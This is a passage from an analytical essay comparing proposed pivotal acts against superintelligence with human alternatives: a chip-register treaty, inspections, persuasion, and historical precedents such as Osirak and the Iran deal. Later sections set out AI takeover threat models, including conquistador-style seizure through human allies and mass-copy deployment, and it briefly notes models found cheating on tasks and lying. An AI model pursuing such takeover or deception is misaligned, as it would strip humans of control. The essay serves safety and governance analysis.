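Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, have drafted such a treaty, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents as one example of how governments could write an agreement against superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each would have a veto. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every member would have to find all its large clusters of AI chips, move them to declared sites and submit a register of them, which it would update at least every 90 days. A cluster is large if it has more computing power than sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

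The draft also bans training a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in writing. The limit on hardware outside the declared sites reinforces the limit on training. The largest cluster anyone may keep there, sixteen H100s, takes about a week to perform 10²² operations, so a forbidden run would take almost two years.

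Those numbers would not stay safe for long if algorithms kept improving. At the threefold rate, a single H100 could do the work of sixteen after about two and a half years, and inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller clusters, eventually including ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and would not want anyone to try. They therefore propose restricting research on better algorithms as well, though they admit that this is normally a bad idea. The main difference between their treaty and every plan that only removes hardware is that the treaty also acts on r in the calculation, which destroying or sabotaging hardware would mostly leave unchanged.

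The treaty is more selective than the machines, because people could go on using existing AI systems, and the draft makes exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology. It could in principle match them in duration, since the drafters have in mind a halt of potentially decades. But it would last only as long as the main governments wanted it to, and a member that withdrew would still own working chips and could start training soon afterwards. Scher and colleagues considered scrapping the chips and the factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed. They chose the milder version because it lets people keep the benefits of current AI and seemed easier to agree on.

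Compared with the superhuman methods, the treaty's main weaknesses are that it is slow and needs consent. The 120 days begin only after governments have signed, and the START treaty on nuclear arms took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Everyone who matters must also join or give in to pressure. The drafters estimate that a pause by America alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. Taiwan, where most AI chips come from, is particularly hard to include because many states do not recognise it. As a precedent, Taiwan does not belong to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty but lets international inspectors into its nuclear plants under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

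Scher and colleagues say earlier treaties show that governments can set up registers and inspections, but not whether these would work on AI. They think their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but say that the political will does not exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeat this in the version they published under the same title in conference proceedings.

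### Fast copies of the best researchers

Other proposals aim to finish the alignment work before anyone builds a dangerous system, without destroying chips. One example, from Arbital, is to run fifty researchers as fast software copies. One commenter preferred this approach to melting GPUs because thousands of fast copies could also monitor AGI projects worldwide and intervene early, without destroying property on a large scale.

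Others thought the idea defeats itself, because a computer that can run a human mind could also run AI at the human level or above, and somebody will probably have built that AI already. Defenders suggested that a more limited AI might design the computers and scanning technology, which would be tested on simple tissue first and then on increasingly complex animals. Critics replied that an AI good enough at neuroscience to do this would have to be quite general. Arbital's older list of world-changing events includes a further danger, that a very detailed scan of a human brain reveals how the brain's algorithms work and somebody then quickly builds a brain-like AI that does not share human values.

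The human counterpart that would work in the most similar way is a programme in which people figure out brain emulation themselves. They would scan a brain in enough detail, turn the scan into a working model and run the model on a fast enough computer. People can outline these steps but cannot yet carry them out, so the programme belongs with exploratory engineering. It carries the same danger of teaching AI developers how brains work as the superhuman version, but it lacks that version's speed, since nobody can say when it would succeed.

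Making living people smarter is closer to existing technology. On Arbital's account, though, an expensive treatment that adds the equivalent of five IQ points, and is unreliable in people who are already very clever, is not pivotal. A widely used gene therapy that raises everyone to an IQ of at least 120 is borderline. The gain would last, but if the treatment works only on embryos, the first adult researchers would be about 25 years away.

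Governments could also train more researchers, which they know how to do. Taken at face value, Arbital's fifty copies, running at 10,000 times normal speed, would do 500,000 person-years of work every calendar year. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. A very large programme might multiply that number, and the recruits would be volunteers who could quit, while it is unclear whether a copy in a computer could. But the recruits would not be the fifty best researchers, and hiring more people does little to speed up work in which each step depends on the one before.

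None of this stops anyone else's research. Fast copies might not need a pause, because they could finish in weeks what takes others decades. Human researchers need one, and the slower they work, the longer it has to last. So the human version of this proposal only makes sense alongside a human version of the first. The superhuman versions are hard to combine because the copies need large computers. The copies would have trouble even under the draft treaty, which defines AI as any computational system that does tasks requiring thought, planning or learning and so, read literally, covers an emulated researcher.

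### Watching every computer

A third proposal is worldwide monitoring by AI. Enough AI systems, each able to understand what it sees, could follow every data centre, chip shipment and research group at once. In *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the AI risk researcher Andrew Critch imagines a version of this, an "AI immune system" in which the internet is far more secure than today and a network of devices physically shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. He offers it as a simplified example and asks readers to assume it would work.

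Readers were reluctant to do so. One pointed out that people could not do that much watching, so software would have to. They added that software complicated enough to recognise a rogue AI is probably complicated enough for a rogue AI to hack. Another asked how often the system would raise false alarms and what it would do about a suspicious computer in Russia or China.

Inspectors partly avoid both problems. An inspector in a data centre is hard to hack, and when inspectors make a mistake, governments can argue about it before anyone shuts anything down. Inspectors also have experience with other technologies. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Under START, inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them.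 Scher and colleagues model their proposal on these inspections, and would have inspectors reach any large cluster within 12 hours of leaving an international airport.

Human inspectors can monitor less than a superintelligent agent could. They are good at counting large, stationary objects, and frontier training currently takes thousands of specialised chips in one place. They are much worse at tracking ideas, so to enforce the limits on research, the drafters rely on interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, and on the hope that few people need watching. A treaty against superintelligence would also have to work better than the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, because several countries have built nuclear weapons outside that treaty and the drafters think even one superintelligence would be too many.

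Human inspection could replace AI monitoring as long as dangerous training remains large and conspicuous. If better algorithms make it small, only something like AI monitoring could detect it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a middle option, AI-assisted inspections, which might let inspectors confirm that a site follows the rules without seeing its secrets. The technology is foreseeable, but it would help only at sites that inspectors already know about.

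### Persuading the leaders

The human counterparts of the other acts all depend on government decisions, so an AI that could persuade every important leader to halt AI research would not need machines. It could get the treaty signed and leave inspectors to enforce it. In one discussion of pivotal acts, a sceptic argued that such a campaign amounts to the AI's makers becoming a world government, which would be very hard to do safely.

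The human counterpart is to collect the evidence, publish it and show people what AI systems do. People have already done much of this. Hundreds of prominent people signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Researchers have documented models that cheat on their tasks and lie to users. Late in 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

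Scher and colleagues, who report these efforts, also wrote that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They believe that leaders would act if they understood the danger. That may be true, but leaders may instead have heard the warnings and found them unconvincing, or found them convincing but feared their rivals more. If they fear their rivals more, further evidence about AI would not help much, but evidence that rivals are keeping to a deal might.

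An honest assessment also persuades people only of what the evidence supports. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if someone builds AI that is better than humans at every task. That share is alarming, but most respondents gave a lower figure. A scientific panel would have to report both facts, while a superhuman persuader could omit whichever was inconvenient.

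That restraint makes the human version much slower, but its effects last longer. A minister who has fallen for a brilliant speech eventually leaves office, and the successor won't have heard it but can read and check a published assessment. The human version also respects consent in a way that manipulation does not, since leaders remain free to say no, as they have so far.

Yudkowsky is scornful of the gentle methods. In *AGI Ruin* he considers setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to give scientifically literate arguments about everything, and says that this would be cool but would not prevent a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. It is hard to dispute that arguments alone would not stop the laboratory, but an assessment is meant to get people with legal powers to use them. Whether that can happen quickly enough depends on governments as well as on the quality of the arguments.

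### One act or many

Yudkowsky argues more broadly in *AGI Ruin* that nobody has found an act weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop every other AGI project, because no such act exists. Critch quotes this passage in *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* and agrees with it, but takes it as a reason why no single actor should attempt one. He separates the outcome, a world in which nobody can build a catastrophic AI, from the way of getting there. The outcome could come from a pivotal act, in which one institution imposes it, or from what he calls a pivotal process, in which several states and companies each put part of it in place.

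He prefers the process for two reasons. It can happen piece by piece, so nobody has to change the whole world at once and get it right the first time. It also causes less alarm. If competitors know that a laboratory wants to destroy everyone else's GPUs, they have a reason to hurry, and perhaps to attempt a drastic act of their own first. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders, and its chief executive might well worry that they would turn on him.

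Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run the devices in the immune system, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he talks about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening these things are, and that a proposal can sound less frightening simply because it is vague. This is a fair criticism of the immune system, but it is much less damaging to the 2025 draft treaty, which answers most of these questions, including the unwelcome ones. For states that refuse, the treaty starts with diplomacy and sanctions, and allows members to disrupt a project if those fail.

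Another commenter noted that a "safer" process could mean one that is less likely to cause a catastrophe itself, or one that is less likely to let somebody else cause one. When American regulators held up COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that faulty tests could do, but the shortage of tests did far more harm. Similarly, a slow process with many participants is safer in the first sense but may be less safe in the second. Each extra participant is also another point at which the plan can fail. How much these concerns matter depends mostly on how soon one expects dangerous AI and whether it will arrive gradually or all at once. Critch's process looks clearly better if there are ten years and plenty of warning, but if there is only one year, it may not get past the first round of talks.

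All the human counterparts that come close to halting AI research are processes in Critch's sense. The treaty needs legislators, customs officers, inspectors, chip manufacturers and spies in dozens of countries, and no single one of them performs a pivotal act.

### Delay or halt

| Superhuman act | Human counterpart | Duration | Selectivity | Speed | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that melt AI chips | Destroying chip factories | Years, perhaps a decade | Very low | Fast | None; an act of war |
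| | Sabotage of rival projects | Probably months per attack | High | Fast | None |
| | Treaty with chip register and research limits | Possibly decades, while states comply | High | 120 days once in force, after long talks | Major states agree; others face pressure |
| Fast copies of researchers | Emulation research, enhancement, more researchers | No delay to others | Does not apply | Years to decades | Volunteers |
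| Worldwide monitoring by AI | Inspection of declared sites | As long as states admit inspectors | High | Hours to days per visit | States agree |
| Superhuman persuasion | Assessments and demonstrations | Can outlast the leaders | Depends on what leaders decide | Probably years | Leaders can refuse |

Destroying factories and sabotaging projects only delay research because, as noted in the calculation, whoever is left keeps improving the algorithms. A pause by one country, or by two without enforcement, also only delays it. Training or enhancing researchers makes better use of a delay but does not create one. Only the treaty could halt the research, and it needs the limits on algorithms, working inspections and leaders who have become convinced they want it. The human counterparts of the third and fourth acts are therefore parts of the same plan and weak on their own.

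Yudkowsky's claim that no human-doable pivotal act exists looks right, on these examples, for anything one laboratory or government could do alone. People have already found and written down the plan for the major governments to act together, and each of its main steps resembles something governments have done before. Whether they could carry it out depends on whether they would choose to.

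## If people could stop the research, why have they not done so?

The treaty that MIRI's team drafted is still only a draft, and anyone who thinks people could stop AI research has to explain why they haven't. Yudkowsky thinks that people haven't stopped it because they can't, and that doing so would require a dangerously capable AI.

He made this argument briefly in the 2021 conversation and at more length in 2022, in a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. In the 2022 version he wrote, "There are no pivotal weak acts," meaning that no AI too weak to be dangerous could stop every other AI project. He excluded acts that people can already do today without the AI.

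Because of that exception, even a successful treaty would be consistent with his conclusion. It would refute his separate claim that people have no pivotal act of their own, which he supports with a much weaker argument.

### The dilemma, premise by premise

Put together from the two texts, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody must stop every other group from building a catastrophic AI, since a few leading groups holding back only postpones the danger.
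2. Either people can do this without a dangerously capable AI, or they cannot.
3. If they can, they could do it now, and somebody would already be doing it.
4. Nobody is doing it, so people cannot.
5. If people cannot, it takes an AI that can do things they could not work out for themselves, and no such AI is safe merely because it is weak.
6. Therefore no AI that is safe because it is weak can do the job.

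Yudkowsky calls a system passively safe if it stays harmless without anyone working to keep it that way. A sponge is passively safe, but owning one does not stop a rival laboratory's research. He compares an AI capable of a pivotal act to the core of a nuclear reactor, which stays safe only while its design keeps working.

The first premise depends on how quickly rivals catch up. Yudkowsky expected five more groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. The blogger Zvi, in *On AGI Ruin*, agrees with most of Yudkowsky's list but is not convinced of this. The leading group might have an insight that does not leak, or might be more competent than the sixth group. People sometimes leave a discovery unused for years, or ignore the person who tries to tell them about it. A longer lead would give everyone more time to act, though Zvi adds that this time would still be limited.

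One participant in a forum discussion defended the fifth premise by arguing that an AI that performs a pivotal act has to defeat the plans of every other laboratory, and those laboratories are well defended. Its makers have much the same defences, so it could presumably defeat them too. This argument is persuasive for acts that work by force, but it does not apply to an AI that helps inspectors read shipping records, because that AI does not have to beat anybody's defences.

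The premise must also allow that some tasks beyond human reach don't take a dangerous mind. AlphaFold predicted more protein structures than laboratories could determine in thousands of years, and it is practically harmless. Yudkowsky accepts cases like this. In his conversation with Ngo, he said that if building nanofactories posed no challenges different in kind from protein folding, a successor to AlphaFold 2 might do it just as safely, but he didn't think the two were that similar. He also said that his model of intelligence rules out very little. The premise is therefore a judgement about particular tasks. He thinks the tasks that narrow systems can do safely would not save the world.

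### Plans for people to carry out

Ngo looked for a middle way, in which an AI writes a plan and people carry it out. He suggested training the AI on hypothetical situations, or allowing it to output only a short, high-level description. Yudkowsky conceded that a planner that considered only hypothetical cases might be somewhat safer. But he argued that a trivial change could give it the real world as its next case, and that a plan that harmed its operators in the hypothetical case could harm them in the real one.

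He replied to the suggestion of short plans with the dilemma described earlier. He said that a plan worth having must have been hard to find, and that he would doubt that an easily found plan could save the world.

The chip treaty was an easy plan to find, and Yudkowsky would presumably say that governments will not agree to a version strong enough to work. He may be right, but that is a claim about governments, and the difficulty of finding plans does not support it.

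People might also be able to recognise a good plan that they could not have found. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky's list in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong that people could not check an AI's proposals. In research and development, he says, checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

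Christiano's point works best for proposals that people can test in pieces. An AI might suggest a hundred ideas for alignment research, and researchers could try each on a small model and throw out the failures. They couldn't test a plan to change the whole world at once this way. How the AI was trained also matters, because if its trainers reward plans that people approve, it may learn to write plans that win approval, whether or not they are good. Ngo raised this problem himself while guessing what Yudkowsky would say next.

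### What "nobody has done it" proves

The third and fourth premises imply that people can't perform a pivotal act, because they would have done so already if they could. In a forum thread, one commenter argued that an AI could suggest a workable act without being smarter than every human who ever lived. Another replied that if ordinary human intelligence could find such an act, somebody would have thought of it already and people would be carrying it out. The first called this "an incredibly bad argument", because the same reasoning would make all innovation impossible. In 1902, it would have implied that people couldn't build an aeroplane, because nobody had yet built one.

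The second commenter answered that innovation is much less constrained, because inventors build on each other's work and have no deadline. A pivotal act has to succeed with the knowledge and resources people have now, before somebody builds AGI. To be useful here, an AI would have to produce insights much faster than people do, since people do not reliably produce plans for saving the world.

This answer does distinguish a pivotal act from the aeroplane, but it does not rescue the original inference. How much we should conclude from the absence of an act depends on how likely people were to have performed it by now if they could. Call that chance q, and let p be the probability we gave to a workable act before looking at the record. After seeing that nobody has performed one, the probability should be

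p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose that p, the probability that there is an act that could stop the research, is 50%, and that ten groups have looked for it, each with a 20% chance of finding and performing it if it exists. If their chances are independent, q, the probability that at least one group would have succeeded, is about 89%, and the groups' failure lowers the probability that the act exists to roughly 10%. If all ten think alike and would succeed or fail together, q is only 20%, and the probability that the act exists falls to 44%.

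Zvi makes the same point without the arithmetic. He says that many failed attempts can be surprisingly weak evidence, because the people trying share blind spots. He adds that anyone who found a workable act might have very good reasons to keep quiet, and that he would not publish one himself. We should therefore expect public silence whether or not anyone has found one.

For a treaty, q is low because a treaty takes effect only if several governments want it at the same time, even though ten clever people could devise one in a month. The fact that governments have not signed one is therefore much better evidence of what they wanted than of what they could do.

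In 2021 Yudkowsky said that a pivotal act would take noticeably better nanoengineering than people can manage, and that this was why he was not gathering the smartest people alive to do it directly. He could imagine only one pivotal thing that someone barely smarter than a human could do, which was to build a friendly AI, and he had already tried to arrange that. He was looking for something a small group could do, and his failure to find it is decent evidence about what small groups can do.

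### Able but unwilling

In a parenthesis in his 2022 list, Yudkowsky writes that people can't solve the problem today because other actors don't want anyone to solve it, and those actors are on roughly the same level as the people who do. If the leaders of the opposing laboratories and governments changed their minds, much of the difficulty would go away without anyone becoming cleverer.

A reader of the list asked why, in that case, the act has to involve nanotechnology. The reader suggested that it might be enough to talk to a few important people, probably the heads of the leading laboratories, and that there should be hundreds of appeals and bargains to try first. Another reader replied with five obstacles: AI is very profitable, it has many competing developers, cheating is hard to detect, nobody knows how far development can go before it becomes dangerous, and there may be little time.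 Persuading one company to slow down would not help much if anyone with a good pitch to investors could start another.

Most of these obstacles affect people's willingness to stop rather than their ability. Profit and competition make them unwilling, and uncertainty about where the line is gives each of them an excuse to continue a little longer. Only detection is mainly a technical problem. But unwillingness can still be hard to overcome. Christiano is more hopeful than Yudkowsky, yet he says a halt would need a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a challenge like this, and the response to COVID-19 made him less confident.

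A superhuman AI trying to stop the research would face the same unwilling people. It could overcome their resistance by force or manipulation, but nobody knows how to make either ability safe. Yudkowsky is therefore right that the AI has to be dangerous if it must act against the will of everyone else. The argument fails only if some of these people can come to want the research stopped.

### Out of reach now, perhaps not in ten years

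The argument also relies too much on the word "now" in the third premise. An act that is impossible this year can become possible later, either because the technology arrives or because governments act.

In 1974, two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published a warning that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) damage the ozone layer. Someone who asked in 1980 why the world had not banned CFCs could have wrongly concluded that it was unable to. In 1985, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which made the danger much harder to ignore, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol limiting the gases. It also helped that manufacturers could develop substitutes.

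Thirteen years might be too long for AI. The premise should say that people could act before the deadline, and how much this correction damages the argument depends on when the deadline falls. If dangerous AI is two years away, an act that becomes feasible in ten is no use, and Yudkowsky's version is close enough. If it is fifteen years away, governments' unreadiness today is weak evidence that they won't be ready in time. AI may also have no equivalent of the ozone hole. Christiano expects no strong consensus on the danger until AI systems already pose a meaningful risk of extinction every year.

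### What a modest AI could add

People often leave a thing undone because it takes slightly too much money, time or effort, and a small reduction can change their minds. A small contribution from an AI can therefore be the one that matters. Yudkowsky assumes it can't when he complains about monitoring that the AI would hardly be doing any of the work.

A toy model of a treaty shows how. Suppose a government signs if the benefit of a halt, B, is greater than the cost of obeying it, C, plus the loss it expects from a rival who cheats and isn't caught:

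B > C + (1 − d) × L

Here d is the chance of detecting the cheating in time and L is the damage if nobody does. Suppose B is 10, C is 4 and L is 20, in arbitrary units. If inspectors catch 60% of cheating, the right-hand side is 12 and the government refuses to sign. If software that reads satellite pictures and customs records raises detection to 90%, it falls to 6 and the government signs. Software no better than a good analyst would be enough, provided it was cheap enough to run on all the pictures and records.

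Limited AI could also reduce C. One forum commenter suggested that specialised systems might improve computer security and chip tracking during a halt, and that continued progress in areas like biotechnology would make the halt easier to live with. On this view, a long enough halt is itself a pivotal act, and limited AI helps sustain it.

In the model, a government that values a halt at 3 will refuse even with perfect detection, because complying means giving up 4. Better inspection helps governments that already want an agreement but distrust each other, but it does not help with a government that does not believe in the danger. Yudkowsky could fairly say that most governments have been in that position.

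### Christiano's reply

Christiano's main objection is to the first premise. He calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided", because the risk can fall a great deal without any single act being pivotal. Aligned AI systems could speed up alignment research and show people convincingly how dangerous unaligned ones are. By fixing security holes and making profitable trades first, they could also use up what he calls free energy, the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

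This is close to the objection in *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, but Christiano adds a claim about timing. He expects AI to help with research in small ways before it can double the pace of AI research, and by then it should be greatly speeding up alignment research too. He also expects systems that can do slightly less impressive things to come before any system that can design advanced nanotechnology. In Yudkowsky's dilemma, AI is either too weak to be useful or strong enough to be lethal, but Christiano thinks there is a long, productive period in between.

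Christiano also thinks the forceful route is harder than Yudkowsky supposes. A laboratory with enough power to restrict everyone's computers would have enough to dictate a new world order. Governments would see this and treat the laboratory as a threat to their existence, and Christiano expects them to respond strongly and effectively. He says that preferring this route to ordinary political influence would take extreme confidence about how governments work, and he does not think Yudkowsky knows enough to justify it. He admits that a policy halt would be an unusual success by historical standards, but considers it much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks survival is. Since Yudkowsky thinks survival is very unlikely, the chance of a halt could still be low.

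Christiano says he states most of his disagreements without argument, and the one about timing most needs an argument. If AI improves gradually, many groups will have useful systems at once and each can contribute something, so his reply weakens the dilemma considerably. But if one group's system leaps far ahead, that group will be alone with it for a while and will again have to decide what single thing to do. His reply hardly addresses that case.

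### Bombing a reactor

Past attempts to stop other dangerous research are better evidence than either man's intuition about governments. The best-known attempt by force is Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in Iraq.

France agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq two research reactors, and Saddam Hussein said publicly that the purchase was the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. In April 1979 Israeli agents damaged the reactor cores with explosives at a French plant before delivery. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the larger reactor before it had operated. The raid took less than two minutes and no Israelis died. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later said that it had delayed Iraq's programme by as much as 15 years.

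Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, argues that the attack had little to delay because the reactor was a poor source of plutonium. Estimates of how much it could make each year were about 8 kilograms from Israel, 4 from France, 2 from Iraq and 1 from the CIA. A bomb takes at least 5 kilograms, so even at these rates, making enough for the first one would have taken between just under eight months and five years. The US Congressional Research Service thought 10 to 30 years more likely. All these estimates assumed that nobody would notice, although French technicians worked at the site continuously and France could have cut off the fuel.

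Later events make the raid look less successful. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) reports that American intelligence judged in August 1981 that the bombing had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in getting a weapon. Iraq negotiated with France about rebuilding, but the talks broke down. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq then began planning its own replacement reactor, but dropped the plan in mid-1988 because uranium enrichment had priority.

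Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to weigh these effects. She found that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also prompted it to start a secret weapons programme. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb. International inspectors who arrived after the 1991 Gulf War were shocked by how far the programme had got.

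The programme may not have been new. Reiter says Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, eighteen months before the raid. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the order produced little. The University of Southern California's Dornsife College describes Iraq's desire for a bomb at the time as more aspirational than operational. On either account, destroying the reactor did not end Iraq's desire for a bomb, and may have strengthened it.

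Wartime attacks on Norway's production of heavy water, which Germany wanted for its nuclear research, had a similarly limited effect. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, hundreds of bombs set production back by a few months. When the Germans then tried to move the heavy water out by ferry in 1944, saboteurs had to attack again, and they sank the ferry.

### Sabotage and a bargain

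Iran's enrichment programme allows a rare comparison of sabotage and negotiation, because other countries tried both. Stuxnet, the worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at the Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced about a thousand of them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Estimates of the delay range from a few months to about two years.

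In the 2015 nuclear agreement, by contrast, Iran accepted inspections and gave up nearly all its enriched uranium and about two thirds of its installed centrifuges in return for relief from sanctions. It gave up several times as many centrifuges as the worm destroyed. The limits took effect in January 2016. The United States withdrew in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits about a year later.

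The agreement did far more than the sabotage and lasted about three and a half years. It ended because a new American president did not want it. Iran was keeping to the main limits when the United States left, so the cause was not a limit on what inspectors could see or diplomats could draft. An AI treaty meant to last for decades would have to survive many elections.

### A treaty without inspectors

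The Biological Weapons Convention shows that signing a treaty is not enough. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969. The convention, which bans biological weapons altogether, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, but it has no system of inspections.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official text. At about the same time, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that hid weapons work behind civilian research and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the truth about the programme in 1992, seventeen years after the treaty took effect.

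Governments later spent years negotiating a way to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the result in 2001. Inspection would have been hard in any case, because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can look much the same. Large clusters of AI chips are easier to find, so the convention's history is a better warning about limits on algorithms than about a register of hardware.

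### Pausing one's own research

Governments and scientists have found it easier to stop work that they control. In January 2012, after two groups had made a bird flu virus that spread between ferrets, leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments, which ended up lasting a year.

In October 2014 the US government went further and stopped funding new work that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, known as gain-of-function research. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, said that the pause halted 21 projects and that his agency later let ten of them resume. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of individual proposals. In May 2025 a presidential order suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again.

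Officials became worried enough to stop funding the work, and the work they had funded largely stopped. This required no new technology or superhuman argument. But the 2014 pause covered only federal money, so laboratories with private or foreign funding were free to continue. Private companies pay for most frontier AI training, so a government worried enough to stop it would also need a law.

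## What people have already done as a minimum for what an AI could do

If governments don't stop the research in time, somebody may build an AI that seeks power for itself, or one that serves a person who does. People have been seizing power from one another for thousands of years, so there are many human counterparts for what such an AI might do. Each suggests a minimum for what the AI could do, provided it has comparable resources and faces no stronger opposition. Those conditions are much harder to meet in a struggle for power than in a laboratory.

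### Small forces and large empires

In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Just over two years later he conquered Tenochtitlan, the capital of an Aztec empire of several million people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage at their first meeting and began giving orders through him. In the same period Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, captured ports that controlled much of the trade of the Indian Ocean.

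Daniel Kokotajlo compared these cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), written for the research group AI Impacts. He concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world despite having a tiny share of its resources, little knowledge of the place, constant infighting, and technology and cunning that are "better but not that much better". An AI might therefore need only about as large an advantage over its opponents as Cortés had over his, rather than swarms of tiny machines or the ability to persuade anyone of anything. Kokotajlo also warned that he was not a historian and that a few case studies prove nothing about AI.

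Kokotajlo doesn't think technology alone explains the conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they knew the country far better. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had practised in the Canary Islands and along the African coast. Another possible explanation is that 500 warriors from one Mexican city would have had old enemies in the others, while the Spaniards were strangers whom each faction could hope to use against its rivals. An AI might well have the same advantage, since most companies and governments hope to use AI against their competitors.

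The allies also make the conquest an example of an outsider joining a local war and taking it over. On Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés attacked Tenochtitlan in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The Spaniards were about 1% of their own army, and the two sides may have been about the same size. The remarkable part came later, when the Spaniards broke their treaties and ruled over their allies as well. Kokotajlo imagines an AI doing much the same, with one group of people following AI advisers to victory over another and then finding that the advisers are in charge.

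Critics of the comparison point first to disease. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* credits smallpox with the fall of Tenochtitlan "as much as military resources and strategies". In reply to a similar objection, Kokotajlo argued that smallpox reached the city only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled, that it struck his allies too, and that the defenders still fought hard. In Peru, a plague and a civil war had weakened the Incas before Pizarro met their emperor. Albuquerque had neither advantage, but he also attempted less, seeking only the ports and leaving the empires behind them alone.

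If disease cut an empire's population by 90% and its strength fell in proportion, a force that appeared to beat an opponent 10,000 times its size really beat one 1,000 times its size, which is still astonishing. But strength may fall further than population. An empire that loses its ruler, many of its generals and half its messengers in one season may lose nearly all its ability to act together, and then the invaders wouldn't have needed much of an advantage to win.

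The technological gap was probably also wider than Kokotajlo allows, at least in the Americas. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists firepower and horses among the causes historians emphasise, along with the conquerors' audacity and divisions within the empires. European infantry had taken centuries to learn to withstand cavalry, and the Incas had never seen a horse. A few years later, a rebellion under Manco Inca wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, though it could not retake the capital. Part of the Spaniards' advantage therefore seems to have been temporary, because it came from surprise.

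### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he picked a few successes out of many failures, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and there was no second Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. That is fair for empires, but it leaves out many failed expeditions. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida in 1528, and four of them survived. Hernando de Soto landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men, and about half came back four years later having conquered nothing. In Chile the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and kept their independence for about three centuries. Albuquerque himself failed to take Calicut in 1510 and Aden in 1513.

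The Spaniards did best where they could capture an emperor whose people were used to paying him tribute, and worst against people with no central ruler. The modern world has nearly 200 governments and no one whose capture would give an attacker control of the rest, so in that respect it is more like Florida than Peru. It is more centralised in other respects, because a handful of companies run much of its computing.

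One success is enough to show that such a conquest is occasionally possible, but the failures matter when estimating how likely an attempt is to succeed. Spain lost very little when an expedition disappeared, and could send another. If an AI tried and failed, people might switch off every copy of it, depending on how widely it had spread and how alarmed they were.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

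Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made a different argument in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog. He set superintelligence aside and assumed an AI that could do roughly what a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Developers spend far more computing power on training such a system than on running one copy of it. Whoever trained it could therefore use the same amount of computing to run an enormous number of copies:

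copies running for a year = training operations / (operations per second per copy × seconds in a year)

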